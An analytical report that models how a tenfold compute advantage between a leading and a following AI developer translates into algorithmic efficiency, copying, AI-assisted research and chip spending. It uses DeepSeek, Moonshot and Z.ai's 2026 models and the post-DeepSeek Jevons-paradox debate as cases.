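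Tadepalli measures research inputs by the number of staff, so those figures apply to a Leader that also has ten times as many researchers. If both developers had the same number of researchers, the Leader's extra chips would help less. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If compute therefore accounts for two thirds of research effort, the ratio is 10^(1+2/3), or about 46.

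### How long the larger gap takes to appear

A ratio of 100 does not mean a lag ten times as long. Suppose λ = β and both developers triple their chips every year. Efficiency then triples too, so effective compute grows ninefold a year, and the lag is

ln 100 / ln 9 ≈ 2.1 years

This lag is exactly the time the Follower's stock of chips takes to grow tenfold, because an isolated Follower retraces the Leader's path and reaches each level when it has as many chips as the Leader had at that level. If the two shared all their methods, the ratio would be 10 and the lag about one year, so isolation doubles the lag in this case.

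The gap also grows slowly if both developers start with the same methods. Suppose λ and β are both 1, neither developer adds chips, and the Leader's research triples its efficiency in the first year. The Follower does a tenth as much research and gains 20%. The ratio of the Leader's effective compute to the Follower's rises from 10 to 25 after one year, 36 after two and 55 after five. It approaches 100 only after decades. A new restriction on the exchange of ideas would therefore have a modest effect at first, even if research depended entirely on compute.

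### Partial copying

At the other extreme, every discovery reaches both developers at once. Both then have the same efficiency, so the ratio returns to 10 even though compute produced the discoveries. The Follower benefits from all the Leader's experiments without spending its own compute on them.

Real followers are somewhere in between. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a following one to study agreements to pause AI development. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, which closes a fixed fraction of the remaining gap each month, so copying slows as the follower catches up.

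Gan applies this to an index of capability, but the same idea can be combined with the research law. Let x be the Leader's efficiency divided by the Follower's, and let λ and β both be 1. The Follower runs a tenth of the Leader's experiments, but its ideas are easier to find because it is further back. Its own research therefore raises its efficiency at a rate of g·x/10. Copying adds δ·ln x, where δ is the rate at which it closes the gap. The gap stops changing when the two together equal the Leader's growth rate:

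g·x/10 + δ·ln x = g

The table gives solutions to this equation for threefold annual progress. The first column shows how long copying alone would take to halve the logarithmic gap if the Leader made no further progress.

| Time for copying to halve the gap | Leader's advantage in efficiency | Ratio of effective compute | Share of the Follower's progress from copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| No copying | 10 | 100 | 0% |
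| 17 months | 3.9 | 39 | 61% |
| 8 months | 2.3 | 23 | 77% |
| 6.5 months (Gan's rate) | 2.0 | 20 | 80% |
| 4 months | 1.6 | 16 | 84% |
| Immediate | 1.0 | 10 | 90% |

Even slow copying removes most of the advantage the Leader gets from its experiments. At Gan's rate, the Leader keeps a twofold advantage in efficiency, the same as a delay of about seven and a half months would give it.

That rate is illustrative rather than measured. Gan chose it so that a follower six months behind would need twelve months to catch a leader that stopped completely. Both numbers are judgements from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Catching up takes longer than the original lag because copying contributes less as the gap closes, until only the follower's own slow research is left. The result is sensitive to the inputs. In a simplified version of the model with the same twelve-month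 catch-up time, copying would supply 94% of the follower's progress if the lag were four months and 58% if it were eight.

Copying stops once the follower catches up, so the follower overtakes only if its own research advances faster than the leader does. In Gan's calibration, the follower's research runs at about 13% of the leader's full pace, so the leader would have to slow to below that.

### How much compute new methods need

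If useful methods take few chips to discover, a large cluster matters less for research than the law suggests. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, tested this with 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3. For each one, Barnett added up the compute used for the experiments in the paper that introduced it.

Many of the totals are small. The experiments for the original transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on one machine with eight chips. Nine of the 36 innovations took negligible compute, because they carry out the same mathematics more efficiently and researchers did not have to train a whole model to check them. Researchers could have developed about half of the catalogue with no more than eight H100s, a standard Nvidia AI chip, or with no more FLOP than training GPT-2 took in 2019. Barnett concludes that export controls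 on chips are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival states.

However, compute requirements are rising. Among innovations that took more than a negligible amount of compute, the FLOP used for each grew about 2.5-fold a year. Across the whole catalogue, hardware capacity grew about 2.1-fold a year. If these trends continue, a typical innovation in 2028 will take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. That compute would still be only 1% of the Follower's training run. The requirements have also grown more slowly than the compute used in the largest training runs, which Cunningham and colleagues estimate grows four- to fivefold a year.

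A developer of the Follower's size therefore has enough compute for almost any single innovation of this kind. But the research law concerns how many it finds in a year, and the catalogue is little help in estimating that, because Barnett could count only the experiments that successful papers reported. Suppose that one idea in twenty works and each test takes 10^24 FLOP. A success then takes 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and the Leader has enough compute for ten times as many successes as the Follower. The catalogue also leaves out later tests at larger scale, which matter most for techniques that help only in big runs, and everything closed companies have not published.

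DeepSeek had developed only 5 of the 17 innovations that Barnett catalogued for DeepSeek-V3, and Barnett thinks even this overstates DeepSeek's share, because developers tend to cite their own work. This is consistent with a follower copying most of its methods from others, though the count doesn't show how much each innovation was worth.

### Whether researchers can replace experiments

A follower with few chips might make up for the shortage by hiring more researchers, who could choose experiments more carefully. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how far this is possible by estimating the elasticity of substitution, σ, which describes how strongly companies shift their mix of compute and staff when the relative price of the two changes. If σ is above 1, researchers and compute can largely replace each other. If it is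 below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of either holds back research. At zero, developers need them in fixed proportions.

Whitfill and Wu collected wages, staff numbers, chip prices and compute for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, for a total of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over this period, and companies bought much more of it per employee. Taken at face value, this pattern gives a σ of 2.58, which would make compute and researchers good substitutes.

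But models grew as well, and experiments may have to grow with them to be informative about frontier models. Whitfill and Wu therefore ran a version in which the input is the number of experiments a company can afford at close to the size of its largest models. The price of such an experiment rose faster than wages. In this version, the estimate of σ falls to -0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are of no use without extra experiments.

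The data can't settle which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a newer estimate that experiments used nine times as much compute as final training runs that year. Assuming the wrong ratio would not matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but if it changed, the error could badly distort the result for frontier-sized experiments. One argument against the version with a σ of 2.58 is that, if it were correct, adding the size of training runs to the regression should not have changed the estimate, but the estimate changed completely.

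In the version with frontier-sized experiments, each of the Leader's experiments is ten times as large as the Follower's, so if both developers divide their chips between research and training in the same way, they can run equally many. The Leader's extra chips then give it no advantage in finding methods, and the ratio stays at 10 even in isolation. The Leader gets ahead in finding methods only if it learns enough from smaller experiments, which it can run in greater numbers. How well small tests predict large runs therefore matters as much as the number of chips.

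### AI systems as researchers

Chips can now supply researchers as well as experiments, since AI models do part of the work. This could start the feedback loop that Davidson considers, with AI improving its own algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues ask when the loop would be strong enough for a self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that progress keeps speeding up without any growth in chips or staff. Their condition is

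(λ/β)·u·c > 1

Here u is the proportional rise in research effort from one more point on Epoch AI's capability index. c is the number of points models gain when efficiency rises by a factor of e, about 2.7. If λ/β is 1 and c is 6.5, u has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%.

The researchers estimate that u has been about 9% since coding agents appeared. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 with its first coding agent. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points compounds at about 9% a point. The staff probably overestimated their gain, so the true figure is probably lower. But each point seems to add more than the last, so this average may understate the current value of u.

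The 15% threshold is as uncertain as the 9% figure. It is based on efficiency tripling each year, but Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate of tenfold for all stages of training. If research inputs still grew threefold, λ/β would be 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, below their estimate of u. But research inputs may also have grown faster, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months.

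Tadepalli reaches a similarly open result with a model that separates the share of research tasks AI can do from how much work it gets from each chip. Both have to improve fast enough for progress to become a self-sustaining acceleration, because models that are efficient at some tasks still have to wait for people to do the rest. This acceleration occurred in 49% of simulations, though Tadepalli warns against reading that figure as a probability. The rate of efficiency progress explained 45% of the uncertainty, more than all the other inputs together. The acceleration never occurred in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, and it occurred in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

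Direct tests of AI systems as researchers give mixed results. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models choose experiments. Each model planned experiments on eight unpublished research problems and interpreted the results, while a fixed coding agent ran them on one H100 for up to 40 hours. The baseline was the best attempt on each problem from a group of 24 human experts. The experts needed 2.3 times as much compute as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same score (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). This advantage has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

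In the research law, a better choice of experiments works like a larger E. However, while models have become much quicker at reaching good results, their final scores show no such acceleration and have doubled only about every 15 months since 2023. Jaffe and Sherburn also chose problems with quick, clear feedback, which much research lacks.

METR found a similar limit when it asked agents to speed up the training of a small language model. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the agents made cheap gains at first but almost none after a few thousand dollars of spending per run, whereas human work kept producing returns. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes the agents as picking the low-hanging fruit, and contrasts their improvements with Muon, which came from human research on the same task and cut training time by 21%. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* says that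 agents still lack creativity and judgement, and that compute could become the next bottleneck if they acquire both.

If AI does take over most research work, the disagreement about σ becomes decisive. Whitfill and Wu show that when labour can replace experiments, a software-only acceleration requires λ to be greater than β. When labour can't replace experiments, any number of AI researchers would be left waiting for them, so an acceleration on fixed chips is implausible.

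### When feedback would make a lead grow

Between isolated developers, feedback widens the gap even if it is too weak to sustain an acceleration. Let q be the product in Cunningham and colleagues' condition, and suppose again that λ = β. Each developer's research effort now rises with the q-th power of its own effective compute, as well as with its experiments. On steady growth paths, the ratio of effective compute becomes

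R^(2/(1-q))

Without feedback, this is the familiar 100. At q = 0.5, half the strength needed for self-sustaining acceleration, it is 10,000. If both developers tripled their chips annually, the lag would still be 2.1 years, because the Follower would reach each level once it had as many chips as the Leader had when it reached that level. Feedback would increase the amount of progress made during that lag.

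If q exceeds 1, the Leader's progress accelerates on the chips it already has, and its advantage keeps growing until ideas run out or another input becomes scarce. Cunningham and colleagues warn that even small differences in technical skill between developers could then become large differences in power.

Copying changes this because the Follower doesn't have to repeat the Leader's research. In the combined model, the gap depends on how fast copying is compared with the Leader's progress. At Gan's rate of copying, if progress sped up from threefold to tenfold a year, the ratio of effective compute would rise from 20 to 33. If copying sped up by the same proportion as research, the ratio would stay at 20. AI could speed up some copying, for instance by rebuilding a method from a published description, but it can't shorten the wait for a paper that the Leader decides not to publish.

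The Leader's advantage also depends on who can use the AI researchers. Anthropic sells access to Opus 5.5, so a follower can use the same model, and its 2.3-fold advantage over human experts gives the Leader no edge. The Leader gains only from models it has not yet released. On the TasteVal trend, using a model internally for three months before release would double the value of the Leader's experiments. Between isolated developers, this would eventually raise the ratio from 100 to 200. With copying at Gan's rate, the ratio would rise only from 20 to about 22.

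## Judging whether scarce chips make a developer more efficient

Under the research law, a developer with few chips makes fewer discoveries. Yet some of the best-known efficiency gains of recent years came from Chinese companies, which have far less compute than their American rivals. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in one year as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. In written testimony to a US House committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan linked Chinese developers' focus on efficiency to export controls, weaker domestic chips and a lack of capital. If scarcity does make developers more efficient, that efficiency partly makes up for the missing chips, and a compute ratio of 10 overstates the Leader's advantage.

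### Three claims that are easy to confuse

The popular idea that scarcity breeds efficiency mixes up three claims, which have different consequences for the Leader and the Follower.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Effect on the ratio of effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| A shortage directs research towards saving compute | The developer's efficiency improves faster than that of equally skilled rivals with plenty of chips | Falls until the leader copies the methods |
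| Some techniques help small budgets more than large ones | The gain shrinks when someone tests the technique in larger runs | Falls even if both developers use the technique |
| A constrained developer that publishes only looks more efficient than secretive rivals | The rivals' private figures show similar savings | None |

The Leader also has an incentive to save compute. A method that halves the compute needed for a given result frees ten times as many operations for the Leader as for the Follower. Unlike the Follower, the Leader can also buy more chips.

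Even a real research advantage might take a long time to matter. Suppose the shortage made the Follower's efficiency grow fourfold a year while the Leader's grew threefold. The ratio would fall by a quarter each year, and the Follower would need eight years to catch up, even if the Leader never copied anything.

### How DeepSeek-V3 saved compute

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model has 671 billion parameters, uses 37 billion of them for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, with slower links between chips. Josephson contrasts this with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 30.84 million chip-hours on H100s. Epoch AI estimates that V3 used about a tenth of the compute of comparable models and performed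 as well as Llama or better.

Most of the difference comes from V3's mixture-of-experts design, which uses only 37 billion parameters for each token, while Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters. Both models learned from about 15 trillion tokens, so by the 6ND formula Llama needed about 405/37, or 11, times as much compute. Chip scarcity in China did not produce this design, since Google used it in 2020 for GShard, which had over 600 billion parameters, as the survey *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts.

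DeepSeek improved the mixture-of-experts design. In most layers of V3, a router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the eight with the highest scores. A shared expert also processes every token. Raschka explains that the shared expert can learn patterns common to all text, so the others don't each have to relearn them.

Routers tend to favor a few experts. The neglected ones then learn little, and the chips that hold them sit idle. Developers used to prevent this by adding a penalty for uneven use to the training objective, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead gives each expert a bias, a number added to its score when the router chooses where to send a token. After each training step, it lowers the bias of overloaded experts and raises that of underused ones. Suppose a popular expert scores 0.60 for a token, a neglected one scores 0.55, and only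 one of the token's eight places is left. If the popular expert's bias has fallen to −0.10, its adjusted score is 0.50 and the token goes to the neglected one. The bias affects only this choice, and the original score still determines how much the expert's output counts.

Multi-head latent attention saves memory when a model generates text. For each earlier token, a model stores keys, which it uses to compute how relevant the token is, and values, which carry the token's information. This key-value cache grows with the length of the text and can fill a chip's memory. In each layer, V3 stores one short list of numbers per token and reconstructs the keys and values from it. The list has 576 numbers. Grouped-query attention, a common alternative, needs 2,048 in the comparison in Z.ai's technical report *GLM-5* (2026).

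Other savings came from adapting to the hardware. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers and scheduled calculations to run while data moved between chips. The H800's slow links made that scheduling especially valuable, so it is probably the clearest sign that export controls shaped DeepSeek's research. Z.ai points out that DeepSeek also chose V3's number of attention heads (parallel units that each compare tokens separately) to suit the H800, and that this number was wrong for other chips. But both examples concern the type of chip DeepSeek had, so a company with a huge supply of H800s would have had the same reasons to adapt.

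### The final run and the research behind it

DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.576 million is 2.788 million chip-hours multiplied by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The company states that this excludes earlier research and experiments. It presumably also excludes the cost of training the R1-series model whose reasoning DeepSeek distilled into V3. US agencies allege that DeepSeek also took outputs from American models, and the figure presumably excludes the cost of any such outputs.

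In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cites a report that DeepSeek had 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, a generation that includes the H100 and H800. He could not confirm the number, but estimated that this many chips would cost about $1 billion and be within a factor of two or three of what the major American developers had. In 56 hours, 50,000 chips could supply all the chip-hours used to train DeepSeek's V3.

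Epoch AI found that final training runs accounted for a minority of research and development compute spending at MiniMax and Z.ai, as they did at OpenAI. Comparing the $5.6 million for V3's final run with an American company's yearly budget is therefore a mistake. A valid comparison uses the same measure for both companies, either final runs or total budgets, and DeepSeek's shortage looks much milder on total budgets.

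Amodei concludes that DeepSeek was not substantially more constrained than American companies and that export controls were not the main cause of its innovations. He leads a competitor and was arguing for stricter controls, so his judgement is not neutral. But if the reported fleet size is roughly right, V3 is weak evidence about the effects of severe scarcity.

### Whether V3 was ahead of the trend

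Amodei's main argument compares the cost of final training runs. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months before the essay, for a few tens of millions of dollars. Amodei guessed that better algorithms and hardware were cutting the cost of a given capability about fourfold a year, so a model as good as Sonnet should by then have cost a third to a quarter as much. DeepSeek's V3 was worse than the best American models, by a factor Amodei put at two in compute, so on the normal trend it should have cost about an eighth as much as they did. Eight times V3's $5.6 million is $45 million, roughly what Sonnet cost, so V3 was on the existing cost curve.

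Compared with Llama 3.1 405B, V3 looks much better than the trend. Meta had released Llama only five months earlier. At Amodei's rate, the compute needed would have fallen 1.8-fold in that time, but V3 used about eleven times less than Llama. The two comparisons differ largely because Llama's design made it easy to beat. Outsiders could compare V3 with Llama because Meta had published Llama's compute, while Anthropic had not published Sonnet's. This is good evidence that DeepSeek looked unusually efficient because of which developers published their compute, though it depends on Amodei's statement about Sonnet's cost and on a rough estimate of how much better the American models were.

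Amodei also expected American developers to adopt any of DeepSeek's methods they had not already found and use them in training runs costing billions of dollars. That would preserve their lead only if the methods work at that scale. Epoch AI expects latent attention, the new load balancing and shared experts to improve performance even in runs of unprecedented size. If so, these methods would have a strong performance effect. Josephson goes further and says V3's most valuable techniques are among those that work best at scale.

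Neither source tested these techniques at several compute budgets, but the conclusion is plausible. Larger models usually have larger caches and experts spread over more chips, so memory and load balancing matter more for them. If the gain from mixture-of-experts also grows with compute, as some studies suggest, V3's main savings favor the Leader.

Nvidia's share price fell about 17% after DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, but Amodei considered R1 much less innovative than V3 and probably very cheap to make once V3 existed. Reinforcement learning for reasoning was so new that no company had spent much on it, and raising the budget from $0.1 million to $1 million brought huge gains. At that stage, a larger stock of chips gives the Leader little advantage because nobody is using a large budget yet. Amodei expected the stage to end quickly as companies increased spending on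 the method to hundreds of millions of dollars and beyond.

### The Chinese models of 2026

DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai all published more efficient designs in 2026. The table compares DeepSeek's V3 with three later models. The compute column uses the 6ND formula, which multiplies six by the number of active parameters and the number of training tokens, so it excludes attention computation and all later stages of training.

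| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Approximate pretraining compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| GLM-5 | 744 billion | 40 billion | 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 552 billion | 16 billion | 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP |

V4-Pro (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026) used about three times as much compute as V3. DeepSeek therefore put its savings into a bigger model instead of cutting its use of chips. V4-Pro still used only about a tenth of the compute of the Follower's run.

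V4.1-Flash followed within months. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that in the company's own tests, the base model performed about as well as V4-Pro's base model, or slightly better, with less than half the pretraining compute. DeepSeek attributes this result to better training data as well as the model's design.

Moonshot's progress looks less dramatic. Its announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), puts K3's scaling efficiency at about 2.5 times that of Kimi K2, released a year earlier. The gain comes from more efficient attention, sparser use of experts, and better training recipes and data. One component, attention residuals, lets each layer choose which earlier layers to draw on. SemiAnalysis reports Moonshot's estimate that this raises training efficiency by about 25% with under 2% overhead. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* puts the training overhead at about 4%.

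Moonshot's reported 2.5-fold gain in a year is below Amodei's guess of fourfold for the whole industry, though that guess also includes hardware. Moonshot's figure is therefore not evidence that chip scarcity makes its research unusually productive.

Chinese developers quickly adopt one another's methods. In DeepSeek Sparse Attention, a small component called the indexer gives every earlier token a quick score, and the model applies full attention only to the highest-scoring ones. Z.ai adopted this for GLM-5 about five months after DeepSeek introduced it, and reports that it cuts attention computation on long inputs by a factor of 1.5 to 2. *Multi-layer Indexer* (2026) notes that Z.ai's later GLM-5.2 saves more by sharing one indexer among every four sparse-attention layers. In November, Moonshot put sparse attention into 24 of the 93 layers of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and in those layers each token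 draws on at most 2,048 earlier positions.

It is harder to tell whether American developers have adopted these methods. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model that learns to predict several tokens at once, as V3 does, but trains with 4-bit numbers where V3 used 8-bit ones. But Meta's Muse Glimmer uses grouped-query attention instead of DeepSeek's latent attention, according to Raschka. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the full designs of their best models. They may use DeepSeek's methods, may have found them earlier or may have better ones.

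Chinese developers also adopt methods from the United States. Raschka found that K3's expert layers are essentially Nvidia's LatentMoE. Nvidia's *Think Smart About Sparse Compute* explains that this design compresses each token's representation before sending it to the experts. This reduces memory use and traffic between chips, and the design uses the savings to run more experts. Nvidia, which has plenty of chips, has also pursued low-precision arithmetic, which Brookings presents as a Chinese answer to limited compute.

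Scarcity has probably influenced which savings Chinese developers look for more than how fast they find them. Burke, the Futurum analyst, told Osmonbekov that American companies at first handled an inefficient form of attention by simply using more compute. That may be true, but without the American companies' designs and compute figures, it does not show that Chinese research is more productive overall.

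### Savings in serving customers

Many of the 2026 savings apply mainly to serving, or running a finished model for users. AI agents often work with very long inputs, so processing and storing text now takes a large share of the total computing resources. With a million tokens of context, DeepSeek's V4-Pro needs 27% of the operations per token and 10% of the cache memory that the company's previous model, V3.2, needed.

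V4.1-Flash saves more by dividing its network into two halves. Most of the user's input passes through only the first half, so the model uses 8 billion parameters per token when reading and 16 billion when writing. Its main cache takes 890 bytes per token, about a quarter as much as V4-Flash's, so a million tokens fit into less than a gigabyte. DeepSeek's first model needed 437 times as much per token, so a million tokens would take about 390 gigabytes, the memory of several chips.

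Customers also pay less for cached text. Moonshot charges $3 per million tokens of new input to K3 but $0.30 per million for cached input. In coding work, over 90% of the input comes from the cache, so the average input price is below $0.57 per million tokens.

Gordon (2026), in *China’s Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs*, describes Chinese models as competitive on capability and far cheaper. Osmonbekov quotes Ameya Kanitkar of the measurement company Larridin, who says Chinese models handle around 75% of engineering tasks "reasonably well" at a fifth of the cost of American models. Kanitkar adds that American models keep an advantage on the most complex tasks. A low price is weak evidence of efficient methods, because a developer can also charge less by offering a smaller model or accepting a thinner profit margin.

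More efficient serving also helps training, because generating a model's practice attempts in reinforcement learning is the same kind of work as answering users. A developer that halves the computation needed to generate text can generate about twice as many practice attempts on the same chips.

None of this has ended the shortage. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, a newsletter article, reports that Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions after K3's launch because it lacked compute. The model is also too large for most small developers to run. At 4 bits each, its 2.8 trillion parameters take up about 1.4 terabytes, and Moonshot recommends systems with at least 64 chips.

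### When a constrained developer could gain ground

The Follower gains if a technique works in its own runs but fails in larger ones. Hyper-connections, which widen the channel that carries the signal between a model's layers, could have been such a technique. DeepSeek found that they often made training unstable in models with many layers. Amplifying the signal by 5% does little harm in one layer, but over sixty layers it compounds to almost 19-fold.

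DeepSeek solved this by constraining the matrix of weights that each layer uses to mix the parts of the channel. Every entry must be non-negative, and every row and column must sum to 1. Such a matrix cannot amplify the signal, and neither can any product of such matrices, so the mixing stays stable however many layers the model has. V4 uses this version. A scaling problem like this helps the Follower only until someone solves it, and the Leader has more chips for trying solutions. Strict data filtering might be a more lasting advantage, if Patel and Han are right that small models need carefully chosen text more than large ones do.

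The Follower can also narrow the gap temporarily if the Leader is slow to adopt new techniques. If the Follower invents a technique that doubles efficiency and the Leader adopts it six months late, the ratio falls from 10 to 5 for those months and then returns to 10. Z.ai's experience suggests that adopting a technique can take little compute. It added sparse attention to GLM-5 near the end of training, using about 20 billion tokens, or less than 0.1% of the total. DeepSeek had used 944 billion tokens to make the same change to its model.

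Other techniques are harder to combine. When Z.ai combined latent attention with the Muon optimizer, its test model scored 33.5 on a coding benchmark, against 38.5 with grouped-query attention. Z.ai had to modify Muon to recover most of the difference. A leader with a different optimizer, different chips or a long training run already under way might need months to adopt a published method.

Finally, the Leader may need many of its chips for customers. Suppose it uses 60% of them for serving and the Follower uses 20%. The ratio of the chips they have left for research and training is

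10 × 0.4 / 0.8 = 5

Better serving methods can widen this gap. If both developers halve the chips they need to serve customers, the Leader has 70% of its chips left and the Follower 90%, so the ratio rises from 5 to 7.8. If only the Follower does so, the ratio falls to 4.4. These figures assume that demand stays the same, but cheaper service usually attracts more use, which could take up the freed chips.

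## Estimating how efficiency changes spending on chips

Efficiency gains can change how many chips each developer wants, so they can also affect the compute ratio indirectly. The earlier examples mostly held that ratio at 10 by assuming that the Leader and the Follower keep the same chips or add them at the same rate. Real developers keep buying chips, and not always at the same rate. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) estimates that the total capacity of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If the Leader grew at that rate and the Follower only doubled its chips each year, the ratio would rise from 10 to 16.5 after one year and about 27 after two.

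### What another chip is worth

Suppose a developer values lower loss and would pay a fixed amount for each unit of reduction. After an efficiency gain of g, the scaling law becomes

L = A·(gC)^(-α) + L0

and one more unit of compute lowers the loss by

α·A·g^(-α)·C^(-α-1)

An efficiency gain of g multiplies the return on the next chip by g^(-α). With a threefold gain and α = 0.155, the multiplier is 0.84, so the next chip is worth 16% less to both developers. This is because the gain has already lowered each developer's loss, leaving less for the chip to remove.

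The result reverses if value rises as a power of effective compute, k·(gC)^γ, with γ between 0 and 1. One more unit of compute then adds

γ·k·g^γ·C^(γ-1)

The gain multiplies this return by g^γ, which is more than 1, so the next chip is worth more.

Both cases can apply to the same model. In the earlier example of tasks made of many independent steps, task length is inversely proportional to reducible loss, so it grows as C^0.155. If customers pay in proportion to task length, the threefold efficiency gain makes the next chip worth 19% more, even though that chip reduces the loss by 16% less than it would have without the gain.

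A developer that can buy freely adds chips until the next one is worth only its price. Solving for C shows that an efficiency gain of g multiplies the compute the developer wants by g^(γ/(1-γ)). Setting γ to -α gives the result for the first case. The table applies the formula to a threefold gain and adds two cases that follow different rules.

| What the developer values | Value of the next chip | Compute it wants |
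|---|---|---|
| Reaching one fixed capability | Zero once it gets there | × 0.33 |
| Lower loss | × 0.84 | × 0.86 |
| Winning a contest in the ratio form | × 1 | × 1 |
| Longer tasks | × 1.19 | × 1.22 |
| The square root of effective compute | × 1.73 | × 3 |

If the two developers value the same thing and can buy freely, they change their purchases by the same factor and the ratio stays at 10. The ratio changes when their aims or limits differ. Suppose the Leader is in the last row and triples its compute. If export controls or a lack of money keep the Follower at its present level, the ratio rises to 30. If the Follower instead only wants to match an existing capability and cuts its compute to a third, the ratio rises to 90. But if the Leader can't expand, perhaps because it is waiting for electricity, and the Follower triples its compute, the ratio falls to 3.3.

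An efficiency gain that only one developer has can also change how many chips both buy. In the ratio form of the contest, a threefold gain for the Follower alone makes the next chip worth about 2.1 times as much to each developer, because extra compute is more likely to decide a closer contest. A follower's breakthrough can therefore lead the leader to buy more chips.

### The argument after DeepSeek

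Nvidia's share price fell 17% on January 27, 2025, after DeepSeek released R1, cutting the company's value by nearly $600 billion. Many commentators thought that if DeepSeek could train a strong model with so little compute, AI companies would need fewer chips, as in the table's first row. The fall is weak evidence for this view because a share price also reflects expected profit margins and competition, and investors can be wrong.

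Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, replied by citing the Jevons paradox. In the 19th century, the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because people found so many new uses for cheaper steam power. Economists call the extra use that follows an efficiency gain the rebound effect, and the paradox occurs when the rebound is larger than the original saving.

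Epoch AI agreed in early 2025 that efficiency would probably raise spending on compute, but rejected the Jevons paradox as an argument for this. Most studies of modern energy markets find that the rebound in use is too small to cancel the saving. More efficient use of water has often increased total consumption, while better fuel economy in cars has mostly just saved money. Because the paradox occurs only in some markets, it can't show what will happen in AI.

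Epoch AI framed the question in terms of the elasticity of substitution between AI and everything else that people buy, whereas Whitfill and Wu's elasticity was between researchers and experiments. When the price of AI falls, spending on AI relative to other goods rises if the elasticity is above 1 and falls if it is below 1. For example, if an efficiency gain cuts the compute needed for each AI service, and its price, to a third, an elasticity of 2 means that customers buy nine times as much AI relative to other goods, so relative spending triples. With an elasticity of 0.5, they buy only 1.7 times as much, and relative spending falls by 42%.

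The history of computing shows that a market can cross that line. Epoch AI cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that the real cost of computation fell more than a trillionfold between 1945 and 2006. For decades, the amount of computation bought grew faster than its price fell, and computing's share of the US economy rose from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% in 2000. Computation kept getting cheaper after the dot-com crash, but the share fell to about 0.6% by 2025. Epoch AI suggests that consumer markets had become saturated, since someone who already has a smartphone gains little from a second one.

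Extrapolating from the data up to 2000 would have given wrong predictions for the next 25 years, and Epoch AI accepts that the same could happen with AI. It doesn't expect this, because AI might replace human labour. Wages make up about 60% of the US economy, a hundred times computing's share, so a system that could do most jobs would have a far larger market than a phone. If AI stalled at the level of chatbots, Epoch AI would expect better algorithms to eventually reduce spending.

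The argument's direct evidence is that spending on AI compute rose more than a thousandfold while algorithms were rapidly improving. This disproves the claim that efficiency always reduces spending, but it doesn't show that efficiency caused the increase, because companies were also responding to better models and growing revenue. The argument also concerns total spending, which could rise even if followers bought a shrinking share of the chips.

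### What companies spent through 2026

Chip purchases did not fall after DeepSeek's release. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

Most developers don't publish what they spend on chips, but the large technology companies report their capital expenditure, which covers data centres, chips and other long-lasting assets. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the figures reported by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta. *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips* (Ganglani, 2026) gives the figures for two of the largest Chinese buyers.

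| | July–September 2025 | July–September 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta | about $114 billion | $210 billion | 84% |
| Tencent | 13.0 billion yuan | 81.4 billion yuan ($12.2 billion) | 527% |
| Alibaba | 31.5 billion yuan | 50.5 billion yuan ($7.5 billion) | 60% |

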